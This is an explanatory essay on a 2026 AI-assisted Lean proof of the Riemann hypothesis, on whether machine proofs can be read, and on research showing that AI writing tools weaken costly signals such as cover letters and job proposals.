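Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The zeros of the zeta function govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½, except for a well-understood series at the negative even numbers.

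The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) thinks this is likely more Lean code than people have ever written by hand. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Elise Cutts (2026) reports that there was also a 250,000-page draft in English, which Alpöge considered "slop" unfit to inflict on his colleagues.

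A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several independent checkers accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

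DeDeo has made no known public comment on this proof or on the year's other machine proofs, so any judgment of his predictions is an interpretation. The clearest result is that mathematicians can now be certain a theorem is true well before they understand why, even for the most famous problem in the subject. *After the heroes* (Neal McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. DeDeo had anticipated partnerships in which the machine devises its own lemmas and leads the person towards goals they only partly understand.

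Aboutness was less of a problem than DeDeo might have feared. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis beforehand, so nobody had to guess what the theorem said. The remaining uncertainty is inside the proof, where a definition could have a misleading name. This wouldn't endanger the theorem, because the checkers ignore names, but a reader looking for the idea would have to find out what the name stood for.

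People also began to measure the proof in the way DeDeo had imagined. Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, calculates how many fields of mathematics the proof draws on and what share of its internal links join different fields. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of all 175,187 files, lists the files that most others depend on. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician, and the map's automatic field labels agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Both projects help people find their way around a proof too big to read, and neither is zombie mathematics. This fits Cutts's view that mathematicians used to be telescope and astronomer in one and that AI is separating the two roles.

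The event hardly tests what DeDeo wrote about error. Finding out whether mathematicians' mental models grow vaguer would take years and require comparing people who use these tools in different ways. One incident is suggestive, though. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of a more general hypothesis, made without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert reader, had been giving feedback for months, and the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the proof. Vakil now thought it best to release the draft, presumably because of Alpöge's news. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the manuscript is 940 pages long, and Masullo describes it as far from ready. If so, Masullo lost a year in which he could have made mistakes in private because of competition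 from a machine, though no proof assistant was involved.

### Will people be able to read such proofs?

Rodrigo Ochigame predicted in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) that there would be an intense debate if a machine ever proved an important theorem in a way nobody could follow. Mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept a proof because they trusted the programs that built and checked it. The debate began in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean.

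Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. He expects machines to produce proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime, because their training rewards proofs that pass the checker, with no extra reward for readable ones. A mathematician could still go back and understand a proof that no one has read, but would have to take an unreadable one on faith. Gamburd thinks the turning point will come when the profession accepts an unreadable proof.

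De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on related grounds. They argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share, so that anyone with the training can check it without trusting anybody else. Anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the Lean check, but they would be trusting software and would learn nothing about the primes.

Events after 20 November mostly support those who expect machine proofs to become readable. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times shorter than the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that deleting unused code saved only about 8%. The rest of the reduction required rewriting the argument.

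However, shortening a proof, which Lean users call "golfing", can make it harder to follow. DeDeo mentions the habit in his essay. Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide, that has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. The readable edition is a partial answer to Gamburd's argument. Training may not reward legibility, but people can ask for it afterwards, and in this case it took five days.

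Explaining the idea takes longer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof in three steps. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes, analysis turns the bound into a region without zeros, and a symmetry of the zeta function completes the argument. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, also leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen hypotheses. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Explanation had gone further for an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, which human experts unpacked in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.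 What Happens Now?* (2026).

So far, the Riemann proof looks like Gamburd's promissory note, which people are working to redeem. There is no clear example yet of a proof that is unreadable in principle. Some mathematicians want more reward for the work of making proofs understandable. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants more emphasis on "proof digestion", which should end with a theorem getting "its right proof rather than its first proof". Grant Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", arguing that proofs were only ever a proxy for understanding.

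DeDeo's argument about impasse implies that understanding a proof takes more than being able to read it. Even a clear lecture on the Riemann proof would be testimony about which steps matter, and on his account the audience would grasp the value of those steps only by working with them. That seems achievable, since students have always learned old theorems by getting stuck on the textbook, and Rubinstein's guide works the simplest case in full, which gives readers somewhere to start.

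Successful reuse of the method also does not show that people understand it. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to a wider class of number systems. A new theorem built on a nine-day-old proof would once have been good evidence that somebody had understood the proof. This one may not be, because Axiom builds AI that proves theorems.

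## Why does DeDeo think capable AI can make cooperation harder?

People infer what is in someone's mind from many actions, not only from building on a proof. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) argue that AI can make these inferences unreliable, which can make it harder for people to cooperate. They released the paper in July 2024, revised it in January 2025, and published it that April in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

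A mental proof, in their sense, is an observable action that certifies something unobservable, such as a person's values, intentions or knowledge. A letter showing that a job applicant has studied the company's products might be a mental proof, but the statement "I really want to work here" isn't, because anyone can say it.

Mental proofs matter most where nobody can easily enforce honesty. An employer can check a degree with the university and dismiss someone who forged the certificate, but can't look up whether an applicant is enthusiastic. Strangers deciding whether to hire or date each other also mostly lack the years of observed behaviour that old friends can rely on.

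### How an action can certify a thought

Wojtowicz and DeDeo take the theory of costly signals from economics and theoretical biology. A signal is believable if sending it is worthwhile for someone who has the hidden quality it is meant to show, but not for a pretender.

This can happen because a pretender has to do more work. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education is a sign of ability, even if the courses teach nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people. Cold e-mails, one of Wojtowicz and DeDeo's cases, can work the same way. When a message engages with the recipient's work, the recipient infers that the sender is interested in it. Someone who already reads that work can write the message in minutes, but someone sending the same request to 200 people would have to read up on all of them.

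A signal can also be reliable because the pretender gains less from it. Biologists use this to explain how a chick's begging can be honest. Every chick uses energy to call, but a hungry chick gains more from the next worm than a full one does. In dating, a long and thoughtful message takes anyone an evening to write. That is worth doing for someone who hopes for a relationship with this particular person, but not for someone who would be just as happy with any of fifty others.

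In computer science, a proof of knowledge is a test in which the observer asks questions that the other person couldn't have predicted, and checks the answers. If someone without the knowledge has a one in two chance of passing each question, they have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten. A technical interview for a programming job is an informal version. The interviewer watches a candidate solve an unfamiliar problem and explain each step, and infers that the candidate can program. Someone who can't program has no reliable way to do this except by learning to program.

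Knowledge can in turn be evidence of what someone values. This is one way to understand two more of Wojtowicz and DeDeo's cases, apologies and subcultures. To apologize well, people have to explain what they did and why it hurt. That requires thinking about the other person's feelings, which someone who didn't care would have little reason to do. Likewise, a fan who knows a music scene's obscure records and old feuds has probably spent years on it, and few people would do that just to fit in.

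### A job letter, with and without AI

Suppose that sending a job letter is worth 10 to an applicant because it improves their chance of getting the job. The time and effort of writing it are a burden of 4 for a keen applicant and 12 for an indifferent one. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo.)

| | Keen applicant gains | Indifferent applicant gains | Who writes |
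|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Only the keen one |
| AI halves the costs | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Both |
| AI cuts both costs to 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Both |

If half of all applicants are keen, an employer who receives a handwritten letter can be certain that its author is one of them. Once both kinds of applicant use AI, the chance that a letter's author is keen returns to 50%, however good the letter is. The keen applicant has saved 3 units of effort but can no longer stand out. When employers realise this, the letter is no longer worth 10 to anyone, though applicants may have to keep sending one because a missing letter would look odd.

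Wojtowicz and DeDeo also consider which signals would still work if AI halved the costs. In this example, the letter would work only if it had originally cost the indifferent applicant more than 20. But if the costs grow with length, the employer could bring them back to 4 and 12 by asking for a letter twice as long. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns of a similar escalation in personal messages, with everyone having to express more and more warmth to make the same impression. When AI cuts both costs to 1, asking for more doesn't help, because a longer letter costs both applicants the same. The damage comes from losing the difference in cost, so if AI helped only the keen applicant, the letter would be as informative as before.

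The same reasoning suggests that the mental proofs most at risk are those that used to take little effort beyond thinking and writing, such as cover letters, cold e-mails, written apologies and first messages on a dating site. A technical interview is vulnerable if the candidate can secretly pass the questions to a model, but much less so in a room without a computer. Crossing the country to apologise in person and spending every weekend at concerts take as much effort as they ever did.

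### Does AI writing pass for human effort?

DeDeo's argument applies whether or not the models understand what they write, a question on which he hasn't taken a clear public position. A large enough collection of ready-made letters would do the same harm. The argument does assume that readers can't tell AI output from the product of human effort, because if they could, a letter a person wrote would keep its value.

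In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) cite the idea of mental proof and test how readers judge such messages. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an e-mail from someone called Alex. It was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, and ChatGPT had written all four. They told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that AI had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a standardised score.

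Alex scored 0.39 as a human writer and −0.94 as an AI user. The group that heard nothing gave 0.43, so they trusted the message as much as people who had an assurance that it was genuine. Those who knew it could be either gave 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as a weighted average of the two certain cases:

$$I_U=(1-p)\,I_H+p\,I_{AI}$$

Here I is the impression of Alex when the origin is uncertain (U), human (H) or AI, and p is the probability that readers seem to assign to AI. p is 19%, although 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit messages in the previous two weeks.

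The results support Wojtowicz and DeDeo's assumption that AI writing passes as human. They also suggest that by late 2024 ordinary readers hadn't begun to discount what they read. If so, the immediate problem was misplaced trust, and a general loss of trust would come later, if at all. But the participants judged an imaginary person and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### What happened to job applications

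Employers on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire freelancers for short online jobs, do have something to lose. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score all the proposals from before ChatGPT, and about 39% of the later ones, from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each addressed the job. They also used the site's click records to measure how long most applicants spent on their proposals. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, so employers were rewarding a small amount of effort.

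Even so, before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it averaged 11.88 on the tailoring scale, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. When the same person spent longer on a proposal, it tended to be more tailored if written without AI, but less tailored if written with the tool.

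Before ChatGPT, but not after, the tailoring of a proposal predicted whether a hired freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time spent on the proposal still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers can see only the text. Proposals' scores varied more than they had before ChatGPT, but employers had less reason to care about the variation.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the writing tool, using 5.8 million bids from eight months of 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, though some of the latter may have come from ChatGPT. Still, people who wrote their own letters seem to have lost credit too, as one would expect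 from the job-letter example. Applicants sent more than three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of generating them.

These are observational studies of one website. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 in which 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience in those fields tried to tell which writers were the experts. The writers' access to ChatGPT made these judgements 4–9% less accurate.

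The evaluators did worse even though they knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT. So AI can weaken a mental proof even when readers know it was used, because they don't know how much of the quality came from the writer.

### When AI makes a signal better

Cowgill and colleagues also show that the effect can go the other way. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

$$s=a+e_n+G\,e_g+\varepsilon$$

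Here a is effort, eₙ is expertise, e_g is the boost that this particular person gets from AI, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator wants to know eₙ but sees only s and whether AI was available. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it just adds noise. If it is much larger for experts, it widens the gap between experts and non-experts and makes them easier to tell apart. When expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, AI makes the evaluator's estimate more accurate if the correlation between boost and expertise exceeds about 0.44.

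Overall, ChatGPT helped the non-experts slightly more, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.072). But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped the experts more, and evaluators became better at identifying those experts. A plausible reason is that experts know their industry's English vocabulary and can use it to steer ChatGPT, even if their general English is poor. This result limits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's argument but doesn't refute it, since they claim only that AI *can* make cooperation harder and try to explain when it does.

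### Can people move to other signals?

The strongest objection is that people will stop relying on letters and look at something else. Employers on Freelancer.com quickly did so. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger after the tool arrived. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and pay all hardly changed. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, access to ChatGPT also raised evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by about 6–9%.

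Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept part of this. They discuss remedies and concede that losing a signal may even be a net gain. That is reasonable, since the effort that goes into a signal often has no other use. In the job-letter example, the keen applicant spends 4 units of effort only to show that they are not indifferent.

But they also ask who gets hurt, and here the evidence supports them. Galdin and Silbert estimated how the market would look if written proposals gave employers no information. The most able fifth of workers would get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers would fall by only 1%, partly because nobody would spend time on proposals, so the main effect would be on who gets the work. Reputation wouldn't make up for the lost information, because reputation and the other visible facts about a worker accounted for only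 about 3% of the differences in ability. This is a simulation of an extreme case, and in the real data proposals kept more than half their value to employers. But it shows how the number of completed jobs could stay the same while better workers got fewer of them.

A reputation score also doesn't help someone who doesn't have one yet. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have little to offer in place of a letter. Science has a similar problem. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. It warns that editors may start to judge papers by the author's pedigree and university instead, which would favour people who are already established.

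Apologies and courtship are harder still, because the effort may be part of what the other person wants. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* suggests that the work of putting a feeling into words makes the feeling credible. Readers in that research judged senders as less warm when their messages were labeled as written with AI help. Employers can replace a cover letter with a paid trial because they only want to know whether the person can do the job, but it is less obvious what could replace the thought that goes into an apology.
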